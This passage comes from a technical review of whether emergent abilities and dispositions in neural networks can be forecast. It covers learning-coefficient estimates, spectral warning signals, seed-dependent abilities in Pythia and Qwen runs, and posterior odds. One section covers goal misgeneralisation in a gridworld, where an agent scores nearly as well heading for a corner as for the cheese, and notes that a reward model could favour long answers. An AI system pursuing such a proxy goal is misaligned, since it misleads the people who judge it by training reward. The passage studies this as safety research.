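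The free energy forecast also needs the loss and λ of the solution that might replace the current one, and tracking the LLC during a run cannot provide these values until the switch has happened. Billa's result of zero is therefore evidence against using a jump in the LLC as an early warning, but it does not test the forecast that Chen and colleagues made for the polygons.

One could test that forecast on these tasks. Checkpoints from before and after addition emerged in a finished run would give the loss and λ of both solutions for addition at that size. The forecaster would then predict which of two tasks emerges first in fresh seeds of the same size, and repeat this at a size where the order is reversed. The test would still require one finished run per size, and it would have to account for the difference between the amount of data in the theory and the number of training steps.

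The finding that the LLC came first in zero of 24 cases is also weaker evidence than that number suggests. The compute budget lists LLC estimates only for the smallest model, so all 24 cases come from one trained network. Twelve of the tasks emerged in that network within 600 steps, or six checkpoints, which left the LLC hardly any time to signal first. If the 24 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. If there are only eight independent cases, one for each kind of task, the limit is about 31%.

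### The sampling settings

Billa reports an inverse temperature β of 1 and a localising strength γ of 10,000, and writes that these values follow the recommendations of Lau and colleagues. Lau and colleagues recommend β = 1/log n, which is 0.19 for n = 200 examples and 0.07 for a million. Furman and Lau used that β with γ = 1 in their test on a small ReLU network.

How much damage the large γ does depends on n, the number of examples behind the loss, and the paper gives no value for it. The training data were generated without end, so there is no natural choice. If the loss in the one-weight valley is a·w², where a is its steepness, the estimate is

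nβa/(2nβa + γ),

and the true λ stays at 1/2. With β = 1 and γ = 10,000 this gives:

| Examples n | Estimate for loss w² | Estimate for loss 4w² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 200 examples, the number Billa used for RankMe, the estimate is far too low and depends mainly on how steep the valley is, which does not affect λ. With the recommended β and γ = 1, the estimate would be 0.49 even with 200 examples. With a million examples, the localising term has little effect, but Billa's sampling step of 0.00001 would overshoot in any direction where the loss rises faster than about 0.2w². His estimates were stable, which suggests he used a smaller n, where the localising term matters.

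Billa checked stability by running the estimator five times at each of three checkpoints, and the results varied by less than 5%. A strong localising term makes such agreement easy to get, because it keeps each weight within about 0.01 of its starting value. Lowering γ would not have easily fixed this, because with this step size and γ = 1, the sampler would need roughly 200,000 steps to settle along a flat direction, and he ran it for 500.

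The settings also make another of Billa's findings harder to interpret. When the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the rank of the Fisher matrix, so he tried the Fisher effective rank as a substitute for the LLC. The two agreed for three of four tasks late in training, but their correlation over whole runs was only 0.32, and nine ways of removing noise left it between 0.28 and 0.35. He concludes that the Fisher matrix misses the singular geometry, but it's also possible that the LLC estimates are not close to λ. The late agreement is also hard to interpret, because a Fisher matrix built from 200 examples can't have a rank above 200, however large the network is.

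### One coefficient for a mixture of tasks

The learning coefficient λ depends on the data as well as the network. For a model trained on 24 tasks, one can estimate λ using the average loss on the whole mixture or the loss on a single task, and the two estimates measure different things.

Billa never states whether he estimated the LLC separately for each kind of task. His remark that harder tasks have a higher LLC implies that he did, and his compute budget also suggests this. At 11 seconds each, eight estimates at each of about 206 checkpoints would take the five hours he lists.

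Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the mixture's loss, which may not be near a minimum for addition alone. If the sampler finds nearby weights that add better but copy worse, the learning coefficient estimated for addition will be too low or even negative. If the three levels of addition shared one estimate, a single curve had to match three accuracy curves that rose at steps 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

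Using the mixture would remove the first problem, but the coefficient would no longer be tied to particular abilities. If the network handles each task with separate weights, the coefficients of the parts add up, so a rise from 100 to 110 shows that the network has learned something with a coefficient of 10, but not which ability it is. If addition and modular arithmetic share the part of the network that reads numbers, whichever is learned second adds less to the coefficient than it would alone. The free energy calculation would then need λ for each combination of abilities the network might have, and 24 tasks have almost 17 million combinations.

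### Language models and spectral signals

Billa repeated the RankMe measurements on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. He wrote seven sets of prompts, with between 16 and 200 examples each, on abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and recalling facts. In the two smaller models RankMe again collapsed early, by 50–75% within about 128 steps, and the seven sets ranked in the same order in both. But in the smallest model RankMe changed after behaviour did, and in the 410-million model the results were inconsistent. The 2.8-billion model has a known jump in arithmetic at about step 65,000, but RankMe for arithmetic declined steadily from step 50,000 to 80,000, as it did for the other six sets.

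His explanation is that the toy models trained on exactly the questions he used to measure RankMe, while Pythia trained on general text in which no ability has clear boundaries. The small prompt sets may also have made the measurements noisy. He did not estimate the LLC on Pythia, so the LLC and RankMe can be compared only on the toy tasks. Howe's previous-token score did change before copying appeared in the Pythia models, which suggests that a signal tied to a known mechanism transfers to models trained on ordinary text better than a general signal does.

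Other researchers have proposed warning signals based on spectra, the sets of eigenvalues of matrices calculated from a network. In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer derived one that resembles the heat capacity of a physical system and examined it in four settings with sudden transitions. According to Howe, they report no lead time, calibration or false-alarm rate, so nobody can yet compare their signal with RankMe or the LLC as a forecast.

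*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the gap between two eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's recent weight updates, in six runs that grokked and six controls. Between its peak before grokking and the step where the network grokked, the gap shrank 33-fold on average in a bracket-matching task and 43-fold in a task of turning commands into sequences of actions. A forecaster would instead need to know how early the gap passed a level fixed in advance.

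Howe found that promising early signals of grokking can fail as forecasts. In 466 grokking runs, a spectral measure that needed no labelled answers gave a median of 34,200 steps' notice. When Howe tested it on new runs under rules fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms in runs that never generalised. It had mostly detected changes Howe made to training to speed up or delay grokking. Another forecaster combined several measurements and gave 10,400 steps' notice on ordinary runs, but it lost its lead when those changes broke the usual link between weight size and the time of grokking.

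Every forecaster Howe tried failed on one group of runs. These networks had learned the right internal structure but still could not generalise, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their ability appeared. No alarm could detect the successful runs while keeping false alarms at or below 5%.

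## A gridworld agent: policies that score alike and behave differently

The cases so far concern whether a network can do something. For an agent that acts in an environment, we can also ask about its disposition, meaning what it will do when it has several options. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Two agents can earn nearly the same reward in training by following different rules, and the difference shows only in new situations. In one such outcome, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

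Elliott and colleagues (January 2026, since revised) studied a simulated mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse starts in a random cell and moves one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese on its first move, and each further move multiplies the reward by a discount rate, for example 0.98. In a share α of the episodes the cheese can be in any cell, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner.

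### Why the corner can be nearly as good as the cheese

Take an agent that always heads for the corner and passes through the cheese when the cheese is on the way. If the cheese is in the corner, this agent is perfect. If the cheese can be anywhere, the agent finds it only when it lies above the start, to the left of it, or both, which happens 29% of the time. At a discount rate of 0.98, the rules of the game imply these average rewards:

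| α | Go to the cheese | Go to the corner | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.778 | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 0.864 | 0.490 | 0.373 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.260 | 0.622 |

With α = 0.01, a designer who saw only the training reward could hardly tell the two agents apart. If the cheese then started to appear anywhere, one agent would get more than three times as much reward as the other.

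The environment simplifies one that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where the mouse has to find its way through a maze. They prove more generally that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a training method that stops within ε of the best possible reward can end with the wrong goal if the two goals conflict in a share α ≤ ε of training episodes. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those episodes, so it loses at most α on average.

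Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced corner-seeking agents until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes. These agents still earned high rewards on the usual mazes, where the cheese was in the corner. In a similar game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of mazes was enough to prevent the failure. In the corner game, 1% was also enough with training methods that keep returning to the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward.

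The theorem shows that training can end with a corner-seeker, but not that it will, and its authors say that they are not modelling what networks tend to learn. A complexity measure might fill that gap by showing which of two nearly equal policies a learner prefers. (A policy is an agent's rule for choosing moves.)

### The free energy with regret in place of loss

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with the regret G, the best possible average reward minus the agent's own. Their free energy formula is

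F ≈ nG + λ log n,

where n now counts episodes. As in the toy autoencoder, the preferred policy switches when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If α = 0, the corner and cheese policies have the same regret, so whichever has the lower λ wins at every n.

The formula needs adapting for rewards because, unlike a loss such as −log p, a reward does not come from a probability. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory and let the probability of a policy fall exponentially with its regret. This leaves the units of reward arbitrary. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the best policy would be the same, but every difference in regret would be ten times larger and the predicted switch would come more than ten times earlier.

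An agent's data also depend on its own behaviour, since a mouse that never goes right never learns what is there. The formula can evaluate a new policy using episodes from an earlier one by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the earlier one. If the earlier policy chose each of an episode's two moves with probability 0.5 and the new policy makes both with certainty, the episode counts four times.

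The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. Edmund Lau found an error in the original statement of this condition, and the authors have corrected it. The condition holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail in a game with dice, because a lucky player may beat the best expected score.

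For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as going to the corner, the formula needs another assumption. Each episode gives a noisy estimate of the difference in regret between this policy and a slightly different one. The average square of these estimates must be at most a constant times the true difference, so the noise has to fade as the two policies converge. Elliott and colleagues prove this for globally optimal policies and say that it needs checking elsewhere. They report no such check for the corner policy, so the formula's forecasts about it are conditional on the assumption. Their LLC estimates don't need it, because they measure the geometry of the true regret.

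### Three plateaus

The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained on 9,600 episodes per step for up to about 8,100 steps. Elliott and colleagues varied α from 0.4 to 0.7, so the cheese was in the corner in roughly 30% to 60% of episodes. These values of α are far from those at which the two policies score almost alike.

They nevertheless found that many agents spent a long time on the corner policy. After a brief random period, the agents learned to move up or left with equal probability wherever they were. Most then learned to go to the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The policy changed little on each plateau and quickly between them. The researchers assigned a checkpoint to a plateau when its move probabilities, over all 14,520 positions of mouse and cheese, were close enough to those of the corresponding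 policy. Reducing this cut-off to a little over half its value lengthens the measured gap between the first two plateaus by 43%.

To measure the LLC, they trained 25 seeds with α = 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.98. They chose these settings because most runs with them showed both transitions. The regrets below follow from the rules of the game, and the LLCs are the averages they report.

| Policy | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation across seeds |
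| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin-flip | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Each time regret fell, the LLC rose sharply, the same pattern of opposite steps that Chen and colleagues saw in the autoencoder. The coin-flip value is the most consistent of the three. Elliott and colleagues checked that the LLC was not simply tracking the overall size of the weights, which grew smoothly. The estimates took about five GPU hours per checkpoint, compared with three for a whole training run.

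Before presenting these results, Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that the regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC would rise at each drop. The results matched both predictions. Researchers had already seen stepwise learning in reinforcement learning, so the LLC prediction was more informative. But the policies with lower LLCs here also have higher regret, so it is hard to tell whether the agent learns simple policies first or poor ones first.

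### When each change came

The theory did not predict the training step at which each change would come. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula afterwards for the number of steps between the coin-flip and corner policies:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − discount rate).

With α = 0.6, this formula gives about 990 steps at a discount rate of 0.98 and about 740 at 0.97. It fits well (R² = 0.993, worst error 9.1%), but its three constants were fitted to a narrow range of settings, and nobody has tested it on new settings.

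The effect of the discount rate makes sense. A coin-flipping mouse wastes moves by bumping into walls, and each wasted move reduces the reward by 2% at a rate of 0.98 but by 1% at 0.99, so a more patient agent gains less from avoiding them. The effect of α is harder to reconcile with the free energy. Switching from the coin-flip to the corner policy reduces regret by 0.116 when α is 0.4 and by 0.151 when it is 0.7. If λ stays the same, a larger α should therefore make the switch happen earlier, but in the fitted formula the switch happens later.

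One can also put the measured LLCs into the free energy formula, though Elliott and colleagues do not. If n is the number of episodes the agent has seen, as they suggest, the cheese policy has lower free energy than the coin-flip policy after about 5,000 episodes, fewer than the agent sees in one training step. In the run they illustrate, the agent was still going to the corner at step 2,000, after 19 million episodes. Some of the gap may come from the arbitrary units of reward or from errors in the LLC, but it is too large for the formula to be useful for predicting when a transition will happen.

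The same numbers make it doubtful that a Bayesian learner would ever adopt the corner policy. It would do so only if the switch from coin-flipping to the corner came before the switch from the corner to the cheese. Going from coin-flipping to the corner raises the LLC by about 98 and lowers regret by 0.139, a ratio of about 700. Going from the corner to the cheese raises the LLC by about 203 and lowers regret by 0.373, a ratio of about 540. A smaller ratio means an earlier switch, so the formula predicts that the learner goes straight from coin-flipping to the cheese.

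The estimates are rough, and an LLC of 110 instead of 126 for the corner policy would reverse this conclusion. But a test in the paper supports it. Elliott and colleagues compared the two ratios in the 23 runs that passed through all three policies, to show that the LLC is not a linear function of regret. The ratios clearly differed (p ≈ 0.0001), and in the sign convention the paper describes, the ratio for the first switch was larger. Gradient training therefore seems to have stayed for a time at a policy that the posterior would skip, as it did with the 5+ solution in the autoencoder.

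The formula is better at predicting which agents skip the corner policy. As α or the discount rate rises, the corner policy removes a smaller share of the coin-flip policy's regret, which makes a direct switch to the cheese more likely. At a discount rate of 0.98, the share falls from 32% at α = 0.4 to 26% at α = 0.7, and some agents trained at α = 0.7 skipped the corner policy. At a rate of 0.99, no agents trained at α = 0.6 or 0.7 stopped at it.

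### Changes in the LLC without a change in behaviour

In every run, the LLC fell gradually after the agent had learned to go to the cheese, although its policy and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the network was learning simpler ways to represent the same policy, a change that no test of its behaviour could reveal. The fall is compatible with the free energy formula, in which, of two solutions with equal regret, the one with the lower λ always has the lower free energy, but they had not predicted it.

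The localising term could also cause this kind of fall, as in the induction-head estimates. With the settings here (nβ = 1,000 and a localising strength of 200), making a w² valley ten times less steep would lower the estimate from 0.45 to 0.25. Repeating the estimates with a weaker localising term would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a second experiment, Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of trained agents using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies both have zero regret on these episodes, so a reward curve computed from them could not show the switch between the two policies. But the LLC often did show it, as a spike or an abrupt change of slope.

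This is the best evidence in the gridworld that the learning coefficient can detect something that the score misses, but the coefficient has limits as a warning. The estimates varied much more, both within runs and between seeds, than those on the training mixture. The signal appeared at the switch, not before it, and a spike does not show which rule the agent has adopted. Moving the cheese and watching the mouse would show this, but someone has to think of that test. An unexplained change in the LLC could be a reason to look for one.

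### What the reward curve shows

On the training mixture with α = 0.6, the reward curve shows the steps as clearly as the LLC does. The three policies earn 0.35, 0.49 and 0.86, so someone with a list of candidate policies could tell from the height of a plateau which one the agent was following. Without such a list, a reward of 0.49 could come from many different policies. The LLC does not show which policy the agent is following, and Elliott and colleagues identified the policies by mapping the direction the mouse moved from each cell.

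The reward curve also gives the order of policies cheaply. Reward mostly rises during training, so of two known policies, the one that scores higher will usually come later. The order becomes uncertain when the scores are nearly equal, and there the other methods offer little:

| Method | Forecast when α is close to zero |
| --- | --- |
| Scaling law for reward | A smooth rise towards the maximum, with either policy |
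| Threshold in reward | Nearly the same reward for both policies, so no usable cut-off |
| Smoother score | No change, because the training episodes hardly distinguish the policies |
| Free energy | The policy with the lower λ until n is large enough |

Of these, only the free energy favours one policy over the other. If going to the corner has the lower λ, as the estimates at α = 0.6 suggest, the free energy forecasts a corner-seeking agent, in line with what Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. It also implies that the switch to the cheese comes later when conflicts are rarer. With the LLCs above, cutting α from 0.6 to 0.01 makes the critical sample size about 90 times larger. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried have the opposite effect, because training more often on mazes with high regret widens the gap between the two policies.

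As in the regression task, however, this forecast is made in hindsight, because the LLCs come from agents that had already learned each policy. It also assumes that the corner and the cheese are the only candidate goals. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the argument extends to language models. For example, a reward model (a network that scores answers during training) might learn to prefer long answers because length is simpler to represent than quality.

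### Forecasting a disposition from the training history

Other researchers have forecast dispositions without estimating any learning coefficient. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards the researchers put pairs of objects in each maze, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

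The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. Their predictions were correct for 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross was more likely to pursue crosses than red objects. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage in the second.

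Their forecasting method describes an agent by a few hidden variables and simulates how training would change them, step by step, to increase the reward. It predicts the agent's choices from its training history alone, and it predicted the preferences accurately, including for types of training history that it had not been fitted to. Unlike Elliott and colleagues, they do not need the weights of an agent that has already adopted the disposition in question, but they do need a set of similar agents to fit the model's constants. They also chose which features the model could represent.

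When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. A purely Bayesian account doesn't easily explain this, because a posterior computed from all the episodes together is the same in either order. To forecast such an agent's preferences from λ and regret, one would also have to know which solution it had reached by the end of the first stage and how hard that solution was to leave.

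*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies a tradeoff like Elliott and colleagues' to supervised learning. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. A feature that is easy to extract but unreliable can therefore be the better choice until there is enough data to justify a more complex rule. The theory predicts which features a network will use at each amount of data. For the mouse, it would predict how many episodes it takes before the position of the cheese is worth learning.

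## Identical training runs that end with different abilities

All 30 of Howe's transformers eventually formed induction heads, and the seed affected only when they formed them. In other experiments, the seed determines whether an ability appears at all, so two runs with the same architecture, training text and number of steps can end with different abilities. The best possible forecast from those settings alone is a probability.

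### Ten seeds of each Pythia model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. It tested four tasks, each with a single text that had one correct next token. In the copying task, the text was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. The other tasks were completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the correct one of two names to finish a sentence. A model counted as having an ability if its most probable next token was correct at the final checkpoint, after 143,000 training steps.

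Some of the smaller models never learned to copy. All ten seeds learned to at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Choosing the right name was harder, and most seeds still failed at it at around 124 million parameters.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and a single question tests copying only narrowly. When Baherwani and colleagues analysed several copying questions in the 410-million-parameter models, they kept only the seeds that could answer all of them, and seven remained. A seed that learned to copy and then lost the ability would also count as one that never learned. Baherwani and colleagues report that models did not go back to wrong answers, but Howe saw the 70-million-parameter Pythia model lose much of its ability to continue repeated sequences.

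### Patching in a later attention pattern

The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues used patching, copying part of one network's computation into another, to find out what had changed.

An attention head's output is S·V, where S is its attention pattern and V is the information it can move. The researchers ran the question through the checkpoint just after the ability appeared and recorded one head's pattern, S′. They then ran the same question through the checkpoint just before and made that head output S′·V, without changing any weights. They repeated this for every head and kept the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the patterns of all 16 heads at once recovered most of the jump.

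The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. Berti and colleagues suggest judging emergence partly by whether intervening on an internal mechanism changes the behaviour, and this experiment provides that kind of evidence. The test somewhat favours the hypothesis, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same question they used to measure the recovery. But the choice was not arbitrary, since about 23% of the heads that mattered for either of two copying questions mattered for both, compared with 5% for heads picked at random. Patching cannot forecast the ability because it needs the later checkpoint, and it brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint.

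Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find it. They tested this on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the correct positions, the network learned almost at once. Adding heads lowered the final loss, even when the total width stayed the same, so each head was smaller.

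If this idea is right, the share of successful runs should rise smoothly with size. For example, if each head had a 5% chance of learning the pattern during a run, and one head were enough, the ability would appear in 34% of runs with 8 heads, 56% with 16, 81% with 32 and 96% with 64. This is only an illustration, because the real tasks need several heads to work together.

### Scores that cluster at success and failure

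Zhao and colleagues used far more seeds, on tasks small enough to allow it. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. They also trained transformers to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that handled the longer problems well and one of runs that mostly failed.

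Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset part of a finished model instead. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. The smaller model gave these results:

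| Share of MMLU in the training text | Accuracy on MMLU across seeds |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or above for all |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model near 0% is not producing valid answers. The clusters therefore mostly separate models that have relearned the answer format from models that have not, and relearning a format takes much less than knowing law or history. With 10% MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned the format in every run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

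Their third kind of experiment concerns English grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving "does", the main auxiliary verb. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, here "doesn't". The questions in the training data fit both rules, but the other sentences can favour one or the other. Among 80 six-layer transformers trained mostly on sentences that favour the correct rule, most applied it every time and some never did. Three-layer transformers clustered around 70%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they had too little capacity to learn either rule consistently.

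### Why an average over seeds looks smooth

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failing runs score 0%, and the share of successes rises with model size.

| Share of successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 45% | 41% | 0% |
| 55% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, although no run scores 41% or 50%. The most common score jumps as soon as successes outnumber failures. Someone who trains one model per size sees neither the average nor the most common score. Between the two middle rows, that person has a 30% chance of seeing a jump from failure to success, a 20% chance of a drop from success to failure, and a 50% chance of no change. Most published scaling curves come from one run per size, so some of their jumps and dips may be due to the random seeds.

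Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the networks became wider because the share of successful runs dipped. The scores of the successful runs improved throughout.

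One change was abrupt in the addition task, where no network generalised to longer numbers until it had three layers, or two heads per layer, and then a cluster of runs did well. Zhao and colleagues call this size the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model of its size cannot learn an ability. If one run in ten succeeds, three runs will all fail 73% of the time.

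Averaging across runs also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. In the grammar task, the share of successful runs changed abruptly, so the average jumped from near 0% to 80% when sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data.

### Clusters under a continuous score

All-or-nothing scoring can create clusters as well as jumps. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, each with the same loss ℓ, so the chance of getting the whole answer right is exp(−40ℓ). If ℓ varies across seeds from 0.0001 to 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the seeds will score above 90% and about a third below 10%, with the rest thinly spread in between. The exact-match scores would form two clusters even though log ℓ is evenly spread.

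Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous scores. For addition, they averaged the largest token loss in each answer over all answers, and the clusters remained. For the smaller Qwen model trained on 10% MMLU, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of the loss (p < 0.001). The loss also separated groups of weak models that accuracy had grouped together. The evidence is less clear for counting, where the losses of the failing runs form only a broad hump.

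The scoring rule thus cannot explain all of the clustering. A supporter of the scoring-rule account could reply that the share of successful runs still changes smoothly beneath the jump, so a forecaster can extrapolate it. That works for addition but requires many runs at each size. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 80 runs and 16 with ten.

### One loss, two outcomes

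A scaling law predicts one pretraining loss for each model size, which would have been a reasonable forecast for the Qwen models. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak, but their MMLU scores fell into clusters. Knowing a run's exact loss would help little in predicting which cluster it belonged to.

A loss threshold gives one answer per loss, so it predicts that all these runs have the ability or that none do. A curve could instead give the probability of having the ability at each loss, but fitting it takes many seeds. The three main models of Du and colleagues agree with one another, but with a single run at each size, they cannot show whether repeated runs would form a second cluster.

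### Odds from the free energy

The free energy account yields a probability, because the posterior spreads its weight over solutions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the logarithm of the odds of solution A against solution B as

n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n,

leaving out smaller terms. This is B's free energy minus A's, so the odds are the exponential of the free-energy difference. For the hexagon against the pentagon in the toy autoencoder, the loss term is 0.02055n and the complexity term is −1.5 log n. Chen and colleagues also include the prior, which divides the odds by about 16 at every n.

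| Examples n | Odds for the hexagon, loss and λ only | Odds with the prior | Share of hexagons with the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 600 | 15 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 700 | 95 | 6.1 | 86% |

The last column assumes an average dataset, so even for a Bayesian learner it may not match the share of training runs that end with a hexagon. At n = 600, about 100 examples should have the sixth input active. Each extra one raises the log odds of a hexagon by about 0.32, because the pentagon handles that input badly and the other inputs slightly better than the hexagon does. A dataset with 109 such examples, about one standard deviation more, makes the odds of a hexagon about 17 times higher. If each run draws its own data, the outcomes will be more mixed than the table suggests.

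### Do training runs follow the odds?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction, stayed constant during training and had an effective temperature of 1. The probability that a run ends at a given minimum would then be proportional to that minimum's share of the posterior.

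For simple classifiers, researchers have compared training outcomes directly with the posterior. The method in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is to train a network many times from random weights, count how often it ends up computing a particular function, and compare that frequency with the function's approximate posterior probability. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made such comparisons across a range of architectures and datasets and found that the posterior was the main influence on which function SGD reached, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. This supports using the posterior to separate likely outcomes from very unlikely ones, but it does not show that the posterior can distinguish a 30% success rate from a 70% one.

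The polygon results are less encouraging. At 1,000 examples, the formula with the prior gives the hexagon odds of about 1,700 to 1 over the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from one to the other. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of those runs started near a square and the rest from posterior samples drawn with only 100 examples, rather than from ordinary random weights. But in an ordinary run the seed determines the starting point, which the formula doesn't include.

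Wang and Murfet ran the closest test of the odds. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data also fitted a simpler-looking rule that accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules classify the training data perfectly, so the formula predicts that networks should learn the one with the lower λ. Strings on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", show which rule a network has learned. Wang and Murfet added strings to the training data to change the LLC of one solution relative to the other, then trained 100 new models on each mixture.

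| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on revealing strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With strings that are nearly nested | Rises for nesting models, hardly changes for counting models | 0.004 |
| With strings that have nearly equal counts | Falls for all, most for nesting models | 0.497 |

High accuracy means the network has learned nesting. Both shifts go in the direction that the measured LLCs imply. The second change to the LLC was unintended, as the researchers had meant to raise the LLC of counting. They say the match between SGD and the posterior remains a hypothesis. They predicted the direction of each shift but not its size. The added strings could also have changed which rule is easier to learn by gradient descent, without any role for λ.

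The sizes of these changes would be hard to predict. If we treat the average accuracy as the share of nesting models, the odds of nesting rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in the last row. With 100,000 training examples, for instance, the formula gives a change of 0.07 in the difference between the two learning coefficients for that rise. In the gridworld, LLC estimates for the same policy varied by far more than 0.07 from seed to seed.

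The formula also doesn't easily explain why mixed outcomes occur across such a wide range of network widths. Each addition run saw about 1.9 million sequences, so log n is about 14.5. If both clusters fit the training data equally well, the success share is between 10% and 90% only when the difference in λ falls within a range 0.3 wide. Constant terms can shift this range but not widen it, and raising the temperature of the posterior a thousandfold would widen it only to about 0.6. Yet both clusters were present from two heads per layer up to the widest networks, with twelve. It would be a strange coincidence if two learning coefficients stayed so closely matched over a sixfold increase in width. The idea that heads find patterns by chance avoids this problem, because the share can then rise slowly with the number of heads.

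No published study appears to have compared posterior odds with how often training produces a given ability in a language model. The addition task would be a practical starting point, since 200 runs per size already give the frequencies. One could estimate the loss and λ of a run from each cluster at several widths and check whether the difference in λ varies with the share of successful runs. The Pythia seeds would allow a similar comparison at the smaller sizes, where some runs learned to copy and others did not.
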